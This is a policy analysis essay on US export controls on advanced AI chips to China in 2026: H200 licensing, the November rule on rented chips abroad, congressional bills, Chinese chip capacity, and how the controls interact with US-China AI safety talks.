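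The laboratory test also lets the United States collect a duty on the chips. Sales directly from a factory in Taiwan remain under the presumption of denial, so the chips must pass through the United States, and Trump imposed a 25 per cent duty on such chips on the day of the new policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Chinese buyers may have helped to shape the conditions. According to a congressional committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's lawyer Tim Teter, Commerce showed Nvidia its draft, and Alibaba and ByteDance, two Chinese technology companies, suggested edits through Nvidia. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (2026) adds that nobody knows whether Commerce adopted any of the edits.

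The House Foreign Affairs Committee published the licensing figures on 19 November 2026, the day of the Shenzhen meeting. From December 2025 to May 2026, BIS approved the sale of 879,868 chips to Chinese companies, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026). That is about a quarter of the 3.4 million the sellers had applied for. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) lists 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. All four are on the Pentagon's list of companies it considers linked to China's armed forces, and together they account for 31 per cent of the approvals.

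Even if all the approved chips were H200s, the slower of the two models, their combined TPP would be about 14 billion, equal to that of almost six million H20s. But Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) cites a Reuters report that none had arrived by May, and Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at Commerce, told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few.

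Shipments then increased for a few months and stopped. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said on 17 November that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, but that it was "no longer shipping" them. According to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*, she gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. There has been no public sign since then that shipments have resumed.

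Beijing had already blocked most of the trade. Republic World reported that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong because China had withheld approval for large-scale imports, while several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each. That stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. At a plausible $25,000 a chip, it would be worth $15 billion, six times what Nvidia reported for the quarter, and the company had said in August that its data-centre sales to China were near zero. Nvidia may count a sale only on delivery, or the stockpile may be smaller than reported.

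Treasury Secretary Bessent described the situation as "a paucity of orders from the Chinese", according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*. This is misleading, because sellers had applied to ship 3.4 million chips. Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise says more accurately in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) that China had largely refused to accept delivery. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but for most of 2026 Beijing's import policy limited the supply of H200s more than Washington's export controls did.

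### The November rule on rented chips

Chinese companies also gained access to better American chips by renting them abroad. Export controls had applied to shipments, so a company that could not import Blackwell chips could still rent time on them in Southeast Asia, as The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) explains. Its engineers would send their data and programs over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia and download the trained model.

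BIS first dealt with Chinese companies that wanted to own chips abroad. After it stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule, it was unclear whether these companies' foreign subsidiaries still needed a licence. The question affected Chinese AI companies with operations in countries such as Malaysia (Quartz, 2026). On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to such subsidiaries wherever they were located, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), but they could still rent chips that someone else owned.

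A scandal then made it politically difficult to leave this route open. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, had bought more than $4.8 billion worth of Nvidia chips in two years, and American investigators suspected it of smuggling some of them to China. In late October 2026 news reports linked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, to a former Megaspeed executive they described as an alleged Chinese spy. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang resigned on 12 November but has since returned to the job after Trump lobbied for him. BIS released its rule four days after the resignation. The bureau had been holding back such a restriction for months, so the scandal probably affected the timing more than the content.

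*BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes the rule's two main parts. One applies worldwide and requires a supplier to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to a company from China or another embargoed country, or to such a company's foreign subsidiary. Data centres that share their work count as a single centre. The rule also covers chips already installed if their owner later starts renting them to such customers.

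The other part covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that chips will end up in China. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in these five countries, unless the buyer or its parent company is based in the United States and the parties report the shipments every month. An American cloud company can therefore keep building data centres in Malaysia without these licences, but the worldwide limit on serving Chinese customers still applies to it.

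The limit of 12 million TPP is equivalent to about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or two months on its 2,048 H800s. H800s are as fast at arithmetic as H200s, so the same training would take about five months on 750 H200s. A Chinese company could still train a model like V3, which was near the frontier in 2024, on rented chips within the limit, but it could not train a much larger model in any reasonable time.

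The limit is looser for companies that only want to run a finished model. They can answer each customer's question on a different machine, so they could rent a few hundred chips in each of many unconnected data centres. The rule also exempts computing that serves only commercial recommender systems, such as software that picks the next product or video for a user. BIS can close some of these gaps case by case by telling a supplier that a particular data centre is too risky.

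Enforcement depends on data-centre owners and chip suppliers that would rather not question their customers. A data-centre owner in Malaysia has to find out who controls its customers, and a supplier has to treat missing information as a warning sign. In July Nvidia said that the proposal before Congress to regulate remote access could have a material impact on its business. Kress later said that the new rule would not reduce Nvidia's total revenue because other buyers were waiting for its chips. The Vanguard USA reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue next year. If Jefferies is even roughly right, the foreign data centres affected by the rule were buying many chips, though not only for Chinese customers.

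Data centres that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence. The trade truce expires on 10 January, so Beijing will have to decide whether to extend it before anyone knows how strictly BIS will apply the rule.

### What Congress is considering

Members of Congress want to write several of these restrictions into law. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four bills:

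| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress a larger role in reviewing chip exports and changes to the export rules |
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track the location of advanced chips and report suspected diversion |
| MATCH Act | Press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to stop selling and servicing advanced chipmaking tools for China |
| Remote Access Security Act | Give Commerce explicit authority over the renting of chips abroad |

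The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the first of these bills by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, even though the White House opposed it, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The committee advanced the MATCH Act in April. Its chairman, Brian Mast, said in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that China "can't make their own chips" without these tools and probably won't be able to for years. China does make AI chips, so he presumably meant the most advanced ones.

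Supporters hope to attach the bills to the annual defence bill, which Trump needs. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures will pass at up to 65 per cent. A similar attempt failed a year earlier, when a bill to give American buyers priority for chips was left out of the final text after Huang met Trump. This time the Republicans have a reason to hurry, because the Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Nvidia has also made some concessions. It will require some foreign cloud companies to use its chip-tracking technology, and it says it is open to limits on exports to American adversaries.

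The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* argues that the bills would together turn export controls from "an executive bargaining chip" into law that no president could trade away. According to Head Topics, Trump told Fox News in November that Blackwell sales to China might be possible in two or three years, once the chips are no longer the most advanced. If Congress can block export licences, that offer will be worth less to Xi in any negotiation.

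### Where China's computing power comes from

No government publishes a count of the AI chips that Chinese companies use, so every total is an estimate. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 nearly a third of China's advanced computing power would come from data centres rented overseas and another 7 per cent from smuggled chips. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, which reports the forecast, doesn't break down the remaining 60 per cent or so into lawful imports and Chinese chips.

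| Source | What is known about its size | Situation in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | Nearly a third of the forecast total for the end of 2027 | Needs a licence above 12 million TPP per data centre |
| Smuggled | 7 per cent of the same forecast | Under investigation; Congress may require tracking |
| Licensed imports | 879,868 chips approved, far fewer delivered | Nvidia has stopped shipments |
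| Chinese chips | Part of the remaining 60 per cent | Growing, but short of advanced tools and memory |

If BIS enforced its rules perfectly, China could lose up to two-fifths of the computing power in this forecast. That is an upper bound, because some renting will stay below the limit, some will receive licences, and smugglers have been hard to stop. Huang admitted to Congress under oath on 1 December that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times. Reuters reported in November that a Chinese university with close ties to the army had bought H200s despite being on an American blacklist.

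The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models, suggesting that developers trained them on Blackwell chips. The study presents this as support for earlier American accusations, but it doesn't show that anyone broke the law, because until November a Chinese company could lawfully rent Blackwell chips from a foreign owner.

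Huawei is the main Chinese maker of AI chips. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 that year, and Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that it planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. The 910C has a TPP of roughly 12,000, so if Huawei met its plan, these chips would have a combined TPP of about 7 billion, half that of the American chips that BIS approved in six months. This helps explain why Chinese companies applied for the H200 in such numbers, and why a government that wants customers for Huawei would keep the H200 out.

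Huawei's published roadmap shows that it plans to release a chip with a TPP of about 16,000 at the end of 2027, a figure Nvidia reached in 2022 with the H100. The roadmap is a good measure of how far behind Huawei's designs are, since the company has no reason to understate its progress. Bessent's view that China's chipmakers are "probably many years behind" therefore seems fair for single chips.

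The gap between whole systems is smaller than between individual chips. Huawei connects 384 of its chips in one machine, which SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated in 2025 was faster than Nvidia's 72-chip Blackwell system but used almost four times as much electricity. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than it can replace the missing chips. But using more chips to make up for weaker ones requires more factory output, which the controls on tools and memory restrict.

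### Whether the controls slow China down

Chinese executives with something to lose say the controls hurt. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the November rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Such statements are more convincing than those of American officials, who have a policy to defend. After a secret briefing in April 2026, the chairmen of two House committees said the controls had strengthened America's advantage (House Intelligence Committee, *Chairmen Crawford, Mast Statement on Joint Briefing on Tech Competition with China*, 2026), but the public can't check what they heard.

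The two countries' models differ less than their chips do. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated at the start of 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. According to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, CNBC reported at the end of November that tighter access to Nvidia chips and efforts to stop the copying of models could widen the gap through 2027. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms analyst, told the newspaper that the gap "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much.

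The controls may have set China back by more than the gap of some months, because Chinese developers also narrow that gap in ways that require no extra chips. They make their training more efficient, learn from published research and, if the American accusations are true, copy the behaviour of American models. A chip shortage probably affects how many experiments a developer can run and how many customers it can serve more than it affects the test scores of its best model. However, some of the gap would exist without the controls, since American companies started earlier and spend more.

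There is also a strong case that the controls help China's chip industry. Customers who cannot buy from Nvidia have to buy from Huawei or Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, and adapt their software. Huang has argued for years that keeping Nvidia out of China gives Huawei a protected home market. Global Times quotes analyst Ma Jihua as saying that a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the switch to domestic chips. Switching is easiest for running models. Chen Jing of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute told the paper that Huawei and Cambricon chips can already do much of this work. vLLM Ascend, a free software project, supports DeepSeek's V4-Pro model on several Huawei systems.

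Some of the evidence for this growth is weaker than it looks. SMIC, China's largest foundry, reported that its monthly capacity had reached about 1.12 million wafers (the silicon discs from which chips are cut) in September, 10 per cent more than a year earlier. But that figure covers all of SMIC's products, most of which are much simpler than an AI chip. Xiang says the remaining bottleneck is the most advanced lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. China cannot buy these machines, and protecting its chipmakers from foreign competition does not provide them.

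Washington allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China, but in 2026 Beijing held back most of the deliveries to reduce China's dependence on American technology. This suggests that selling China more Nvidia chips would not stop its drive to make its own. China's leaders had probably concluded from the earlier bans that Washington could withdraw any permission to sell, as it did with the H20 in 2025. The early controls may therefore have started a Chinese chip programme that later concessions can't reverse.

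Both effects can be real because the controls deny China chips now, while new factories and designs take years to make up the loss. On present evidence, China will remain short of computing power until at least the end of 2027, more so for training large models than for running them. Beijing would therefore benefit from looser controls, but the H200 affair suggests that offering it chips a generation old is no longer enough to win major concessions.

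### Copied models, blacklists and tariffs

American companies and officials also accuse Chinese developers of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a very large number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model to give similar answers. This is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Developers routinely distill their own models, but American companies forbid customers to build competing models this way.

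In February 2026 Anthropic said that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models for distillation. The numbers come from a competitor that also favours strict chip controls, though it is well placed to see who uses its service. The two House chairmen listed distillation, along with smuggling and remote access, among the ways China was trying to "cheat and steal its way to winning". Chip controls can't directly prevent distillation and may even encourage it, because a developer with few chips has more to gain from a method that saves computing power.

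The blacklists are a separate source of friction, and their legal effects differ. A company on the Entity List needs a licence for American goods. The Pentagon's list of companies with military links does not by itself stop exports, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could approve chips for Tencent and Alibaba. Under the trade truce, BIS suspended its rule on affiliates of listed companies only until 9 November 2026. The governments have since extended the truce to January, but it is unclear whether the extension covers this rule.

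Washington may impose new tariffs after investigating whether China builds more factories than its markets need. The investigation falls under Section 301 of the Trade Act, which lets the president impose duties on unfair trade. Trade Representative Jamieson Greer expects to finish it by the end of the year, shortly before the truce expires. People familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that any new duties would not lift the overall rate above the level Trump has agreed with China, according to The Straits Times.

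## Why Washington talks while it restricts

On 10 November 2026, six days before the rule on rented chips, Scott Bessent made the American government's fullest public case for discussing AI with a rival. He was speaking to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York organisation that promotes contact between the two countries. The United States wanted "to de-risk, not to decouple", according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026), meaning it would depend less on China for sensitive goods and keep trading in the rest. He presented the AI Dialogue alongside the new trade and investment boards, as a way to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings. He also told his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries, The Straits Times reports.

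In September, after the New York talks, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said that export controls had not been on the agenda when the two sides discussed AI, according to The Business Times' *Bessent hails ‘very successful’ China talks on AI, trade*.

Put together, the statements of Bessent and his colleagues amount to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. A lead in AI, which depends on a lead in computing power, keeps the United States safe and makes China willing to talk.
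2. Some dangers of AI threaten both countries, whichever of them is ahead.
3. Officials can work on those dangers without discussing the chip controls.
4. Washington can therefore restrict China's access to chips and hold safety talks at the same time, without giving up either for the sake of the other.

### The Biden administration's version

Most of this argument comes from the previous administration. In September 2022, three weeks before the first broad chip controls, Biden's national security adviser Jake Sullivan said that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips. In April 2023 he said that Washington was for de-risking, not decoupling, and compared its controls to a high fence around a small yard. Biden's officials went to the Geneva talks on the same basis. In *Bessent says Commerce Department responsible for not restricting Nvidia chips to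 China*, Catalini and Rugaber write that the controls have aimed to protect the lead of American technology companies since Biden's time.

The two administrations differ in how firmly they have refused to bargain over export controls. Biden's officials said the chip rules were a matter of national security and could not be exchanged for trade concessions. In August 2023 the two commerce ministries began a separate exchange of information on how Washington enforces its export controls, which gave China a way to raise complaints. Even so, Biden traded away an export restriction at least once. In November 2023 his Commerce Department took a Chinese police laboratory off the Entity List, and Beijing resumed cooperation against fentanyl.

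Trump's officials have openly treated chip controls as negotiable. Bessent said in July 2025 that the H20 restrictions had been a negotiating chip in that year's trade talks, and Washington later took a share of the revenue from licensed sales. When Greer says that chips were not on the agenda, Beijing therefore has reason to think that the decision covered only one meeting and that a better offer could change it.

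### Whether a lead buys safety

In May 2026 Bessent told CNBC that the two countries could have "wholesome discussions" about AI "because we are in the lead". *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that he doubted they would be having the same talks if China were that far ahead. In AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models*, he calls keeping the lead "of utmost importance" and attributes Beijing's interest in guardrails to it.

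Bessent may be right that Beijing would see little point in talking if it were ahead. The release of Mythos alarmed officials there, who had no comparable model, but Xi had already agreed to AI talks in 2023. By the same reasoning, the United States should be the reluctant side now, because it is ahead. Trump did sound reluctant in September, when he said he was wary of new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

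It is also unclear how Washington can use the US lead as leverage if chips stay off the agenda, since access to them is the most valuable thing it could offer. Without chips, it could offer mostly knowledge. American developers have more experience testing very capable models, and Chinese officials might accept some obligations to learn from that experience. That could support a modest exchange, but Bessent's description of the plan in May left little room for bargaining. He said the United States would put "US best practices, US values" into the models and then "roll those out to the world".

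Whether a lead brings safety depends on what the leader does with it. Suppose an American developer finishes a model seven months before any Chinese company can match it, the average gap Epoch AI estimated. The developer could spend two months on extra safety tests and still be five months ahead at release. Without a lead, the same two months would let a competitor overtake it. If the chip controls are maintaining the gap, they could give American developers time to be cautious.

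But a government that wants the largest possible lead will not want to give up any of it for safety testing. In June, Bessent said America's "biggest risk" on AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). Before the September talks, he warned that "there is no day after tomorrow" if China wins the race. Someone who believes this will see a two-month delay for testing as dangerous. He has also said that the government should aim for "the most innovation and the highest level of safety", but a developer that finds a worrying fault a week before release cannot have both.

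Some American technology leaders have asked for slower AI development in the interest of safety, which is easier to grant while the United States leads China. But Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*, a brief for the conservative Heritage Foundation, cites an estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of computing power. If that is right, Washington cannot put off using its lead to make AI safer.

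### Dangers that both countries face

The premise that the two countries share dangers is the easiest to defend. AsiaOne reports that after Mythos exposed serious flaws in widely used software, the US Treasury worked with the 11 largest American banks to repair their systems. Banks in both countries run some of the same software, so a criminal with a similar model could attack banks in either. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said before the September talks that the Americans mainly wanted to discuss shared risks and that the conversation could be fruitful.

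Even so, the American lead affects how much danger each country faces. American banks could start repairs early because an American company had built the model and worked with the US government, while Chinese banks had no such help. The country with the most capable models will probably also have the first serious accidents with them, so most of the incidents disclosed through the incident channel might at first be American. That may give Washington a reason to hesitate over a channel it proposed.

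Bessent named another aim in September, "avoiding bifurcation of our two systems", but did not say which systems he meant. If he meant the technology, the chip controls work against that aim, because they push Chinese developers to rewrite their software for Huawei's chips. Engineers in the two countries will then find it harder to compare faults in their models or to use the same safety tools.

### Whether the two tracks stay apart

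Washington once kept AI talks and export controls separate partly because different departments handled them. In May, reporters asked Bessent about news that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200 chips. He said he knew nothing about the approvals, which were a matter for the Commerce Department. By mid-November that division had broken down, because his department had helped write the rule on rented chips.

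Bessent's televised complaint about Commerce concerned Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre company. He said that the Treasury, the State and Defense departments and the Trade Representative had wanted for months to put Megaspeed on an export-control list, according to La Nación's *Bessent blames Commerce's Lutnick for not restricting Nvidia chip exports to China*. The American delegation's two leaders in New York, Bessent and Trade Representative Greer, were therefore probably pressing for tighter controls at home while they kept the subject out of the AI talks.

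This need not ruin the talks. Tarun Chhabra, who led the White House side of the Geneva delegation in 2024, had also helped design Biden's chip controls, yet both governments called that meeting constructive. An official who works on both policies can even be useful to the other side, since he knows which restrictions are coming and can prevent an unpleasant surprise. Beijing also gains from talking to someone with influence. But Chinese officials will judge what Bessent says about trust by what his department does about chips, and they can raise chips with him over dinner even if the subject is not on the agenda.

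Chip exports and the AI talks have also overlapped at the presidential level. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, attended both the Beijing and the Washington summits, where the presidents agreed on the AI talks. After Shenzhen, Trump told CNBC that he had just left Xi, who had called Huang the most brilliant person in his business (*Donald Trump Claims Credit for Jensen Huang Returning as Nvidia CEO*, 2026). Trump's account suggests that a subject can come up between the leaders even when both leave it out of their public statements, though it doesn't show that they bargained over chips.

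Diplomacy also affects when Washington acts. Trump had put off tougher chip limits, according to American media reports cited by Head Topics. Asked on 16 November about his officials' disagreement over how hard to press Beijing, he replied, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there." His Commerce Department released the rule on rented chips the same day. Washington had also delayed announcing new tariffs until after Xi's September visit, according to people familiar with the matter. American officials can keep chips out of the AI meetings, but summits still influence their decisions about chips, and Beijing can see that a coming summit can delay American measures against it.

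### What Trump wants

Trump's position is looser than his officials' argument. In a speech in Shenzhen, he opposed global rules that could control or stifle AI but also said the technology had harmful elements requiring careful management, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He also called for cooperation on superintelligence when he met Xi, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry. A day later, he promised "joint guardrails." These statements are compatible if he objects to rules made by an international body but accepts arrangements he makes with Xi. Bessent's plan for the dialogue fits that preference.

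Trump seems to judge chip exports mainly by the age of the chip. In a Fox News interview, he suggested the US could sell Blackwell chips to China in two or three years and called the H200s he let China buy "semi-obsolete", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Two Forthcoming Nvidia Chips Will Surpass Blackwell* (2026) reports that when asked in early December about the chips that will replace Blackwell, he said China should not get the technology.

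The current rules set a speed limit that would keep Blackwells out of China's reach for as long as it stood. Under Trump's age-based approach, the limit would rise with each new generation of chips, so China would always be behind but would get better chips every few years. It would only have to wait for them. Trump attached no condition about safety or anything else, so his offer gives Beijing no reason to promise anything in the AI talks. He also can't guarantee the offer, since his term ends in January 2029 and a three-year wait would leave the decision to his successor.

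### Objections from both directions

Harding is one of the Americans who expect little from talks with Beijing. He advises officials to doubt that guardrails will constrain China if nobody can enforce or verify them, and he wants Trump to judge the summits by what China does. He cites two trade deals as evidence. China was slow to buy the soybeans it had promised in May, and a sale of Boeing aircraft was reportedly "falling apart" by July because Beijing feared depending on American support. On this view, China can stall by attending meetings and promising more of them while its chip industry catches up.

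Stalling does little damage if Washington gives up nothing to hold the talks, and an exchange of views does not stop BIS from issuing a rule. The rule still came out during the week of the Shenzhen summit. But stalling is more of a concern if Washington postpones restrictions before each summit to avoid upsetting Beijing, as Trump reportedly did in November. With four summits in a year, one is usually coming up. For the trade boards, Harding recommends that any new arrangement preserve Washington's authority to impose controls, and the same condition would suit the AI talks.

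Others may fear that China will learn too much from the exchange of testing methods that Bessent expects. To test whether a model can help an attacker break into a bank, engineers have to find out how to get the best attack from it, so a detailed account of the test would help attackers. Much of the general method is already public, and American officials could address the concern by sharing how they organise tests and what would make them delay a release, while withholding the attacks and the list of unrepaired flaws.

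Each side also learns from the other, which is why some former officials want the talks to continue even if they produce no agreement. Jeannette Chu, the former export-control attaché, called dialogue a form of "self-preservation" for the United States, Chow reports. She asked whether Americans wanted to be cut off from the ability to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". A better reason for wanting this knowledge is that a government that does not know how far behind China is can't tell how many months it has for safety work, and will probably assume the worst. But Chu's wording also supports the suspicion in Beijing that safety talks are a cover for espionage. If Chinese officials believe that, they will send people who know little and will share very little of it.

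The opposite objection is that Washington wastes its best asset by keeping chips off the agenda. China wants computing power and the United States wants assurances about dangerous models, so a trade could benefit both. The fentanyl case shows that a small relaxation of export restrictions can help restart cooperation on a shared danger, and the H20 bargain shows that this administration will trade chips for other things. If soybeans or minerals are worth a concession, protection from a runaway AI agent presumably is too.

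Harding answers that Washington should not give up lasting advantages for temporary diplomatic gains. This argument is strong for exported chips, which would keep working in a Chinese data centre for years even if Beijing broke its promise. Another difficulty is that, after the H200 affair, Beijing would probably ask for Blackwell chips before it accepted real limits on its developers.

Renting chips to Chinese companies would address part of Harding's concern, since the owner of a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer within hours. Washington could allow more renting by companies that accepted outside safety tests, and withdraw permission from those that stopped cooperating. This would still speed up Chinese development while it lasted, and enforcement would depend on data centre owners noticing violations. But the November rule already requires licences for large rentals, so BIS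 could attach these conditions to those licences. Nothing suggests that the administration plans to do so, and Congress may soon make it illegal.

### Treasury, Commerce and Congress

Washington changes what it restricts partly for reasons that have nothing to do with China. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick resisted tighter limits on Nvidia's better chips, according to a New York Times report that Catalini and Rugaber cite. The White House has publicly backed him, and a Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure in its Megaspeed investigation. Bessent said Trump had made it very clear that China should not receive any Nvidia chips "above H100s". That account is hard to accept as it stands, because Trump had approved the sale to China of the H200, which is above the H100, eleven months earlier.

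Some of the delay at Commerce may be due to disorganisation. In August 2025, sources described its export bureau as nearly paralysed, with thousands of licence applications waiting, according to Malay Mail's *US government turmoil stalls thousands of export approvals, sources say* (2025). Experts had left, and an official called the backlog the longest in more than thirty years. The department replied that it would no longer "rubber-stamp" applications that raised security questions. More than a year later, both parties in Congress still say the bureau is short of experts, The Business Times reports. Chinese officials who take a late rule as a favour, or a sudden one as an insult, may be seeing intent where the bureau is only behind with its work.

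The controversy then weakened Huang, the most effective opponent of the controls. In written testimony, he said that Nvidia had obeyed the law and never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. He also said he had never believed that the former Megaspeed executive with whom he had an affair was a spy. China also denies the spying allegation, and Trump says an investigation found only bad judgment. Bessent's side won the dispute over Megaspeed. Commerce put the company and six others in Southeast Asia on the Entity List on 23 November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

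Congress was already moving toward chip restrictions more than three months before the first news reports about Huang. In July, Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, got his AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The controversy and Huang's return to Nvidia added support for restrictions. By early December, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both favoured adding them to the final bill, and the Senate's Republican leader, John Thune, called new limits very likely.

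The midterm elections of 3 November gave the Democrats control of both chambers of Congress from January, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The result will probably change the oversight of chip policy more than its direction, since both parties already want tighter limits. Democratic leaders have promised to investigate Nvidia and the administration's licensing decisions, so officials who approve sales to China can expect to explain them under subpoena. The prospect of such questioning is likely to make the Commerce Department more cautious, even without a new law.

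A revised version of the Overwatch Act would go further and permanently ban the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them, Lau and colleagues report. If it passed, Trump could no longer promise Xi Blackwell chips in a few years, unless Congress let the definition of "most advanced" change as the technology improved. Washington also could not offer the banned chips in exchange for safety commitments.

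Such a law could help the talks in one respect. If neither Bessent nor Trump had the power to relax the ban, Chinese negotiators would gain little by raising it with them and might find it easier to treat it as fixed. Much would depend on whether Beijing saw the ban as the work of Congress or as another decision by the administration it was negotiating with.

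## Why Beijing talks while it objects to the controls

On 9 September 2026, eleven days before the New York talks, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry responded to American security agencies, which had just accused Chinese developers of copying American models on an industrial scale. The spokesperson said that China was willing to discuss AI on the basis of equality and mutual benefit, but would take firm countermeasures if Washington used the accusation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese companies, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The spokesperson also accused the United States of monopolising computing power.

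### The Chinese objection

Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society described Beijing's view as a question. If Washington wants help with the safety of the most advanced models while it restricts China's access to the chips behind them, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" (KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) carries the interview.)

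Taken literally, the objection is easy to answer, because nobody needs an advanced chip to report a runaway AI agent by phone. It also has two stronger versions.

Chinese officials can't see how an American developer tests its models, but they can count export licences. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) therefore calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI talks. By that test, a new restriction after a friendly meeting makes Washington look insincere.

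The other version of the argument is that the controls leave China more exposed to hacking, one of the dangers that the talks are supposed to reduce. Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, wrote in September that certain countries and organisations can now find software flaws on a large scale and carry out complex hacking. He named American models, including Mythos, as a danger to China's critical infrastructure. Chinese defenders can't use the best of these models, and the chip controls make it harder for Chinese companies to build their own. Americans can correctly reply that a Chinese model able to defend a bank could also attack one, but that will not reassure Chinese organisations that need to defend themselves.

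### A slowdown that would preserve the lead

Beijing voiced its suspicion of safety appeals very publicly after 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on developers to slow the advance of their models. He wrote that a worldwide slowdown would require cooperation with China. He also wanted Washington to keep restricting advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, because he thought a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world.

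Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered two days later that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). State newspapers were blunter. Forbes' *Kina odbacuje pozive na usporavanje razvoja AI-ja* reports that Global Times accused Amodei of wanting to stifle China's development to widen the gap, and only then negotiate a conditional slowdown. China Daily wrote that a safety framework "that excludes China is not quite global", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*.

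The newspapers had a point about the order of events, because a slowdown by both countries while the chip controls stayed in place would probably prolong the American lead. But Amodei runs a company, and the American government did not adopt his plan. Within a few days, Beijing had rejected a slowdown partly because it would favour America, and Trump had called the campaign for one a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States.

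On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the AI Dialogue, Trump gave Beijing better evidence for its suspicion. "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other," he told reporters, according to CBS News. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Washington wanted China's assurances without sharing much in return.

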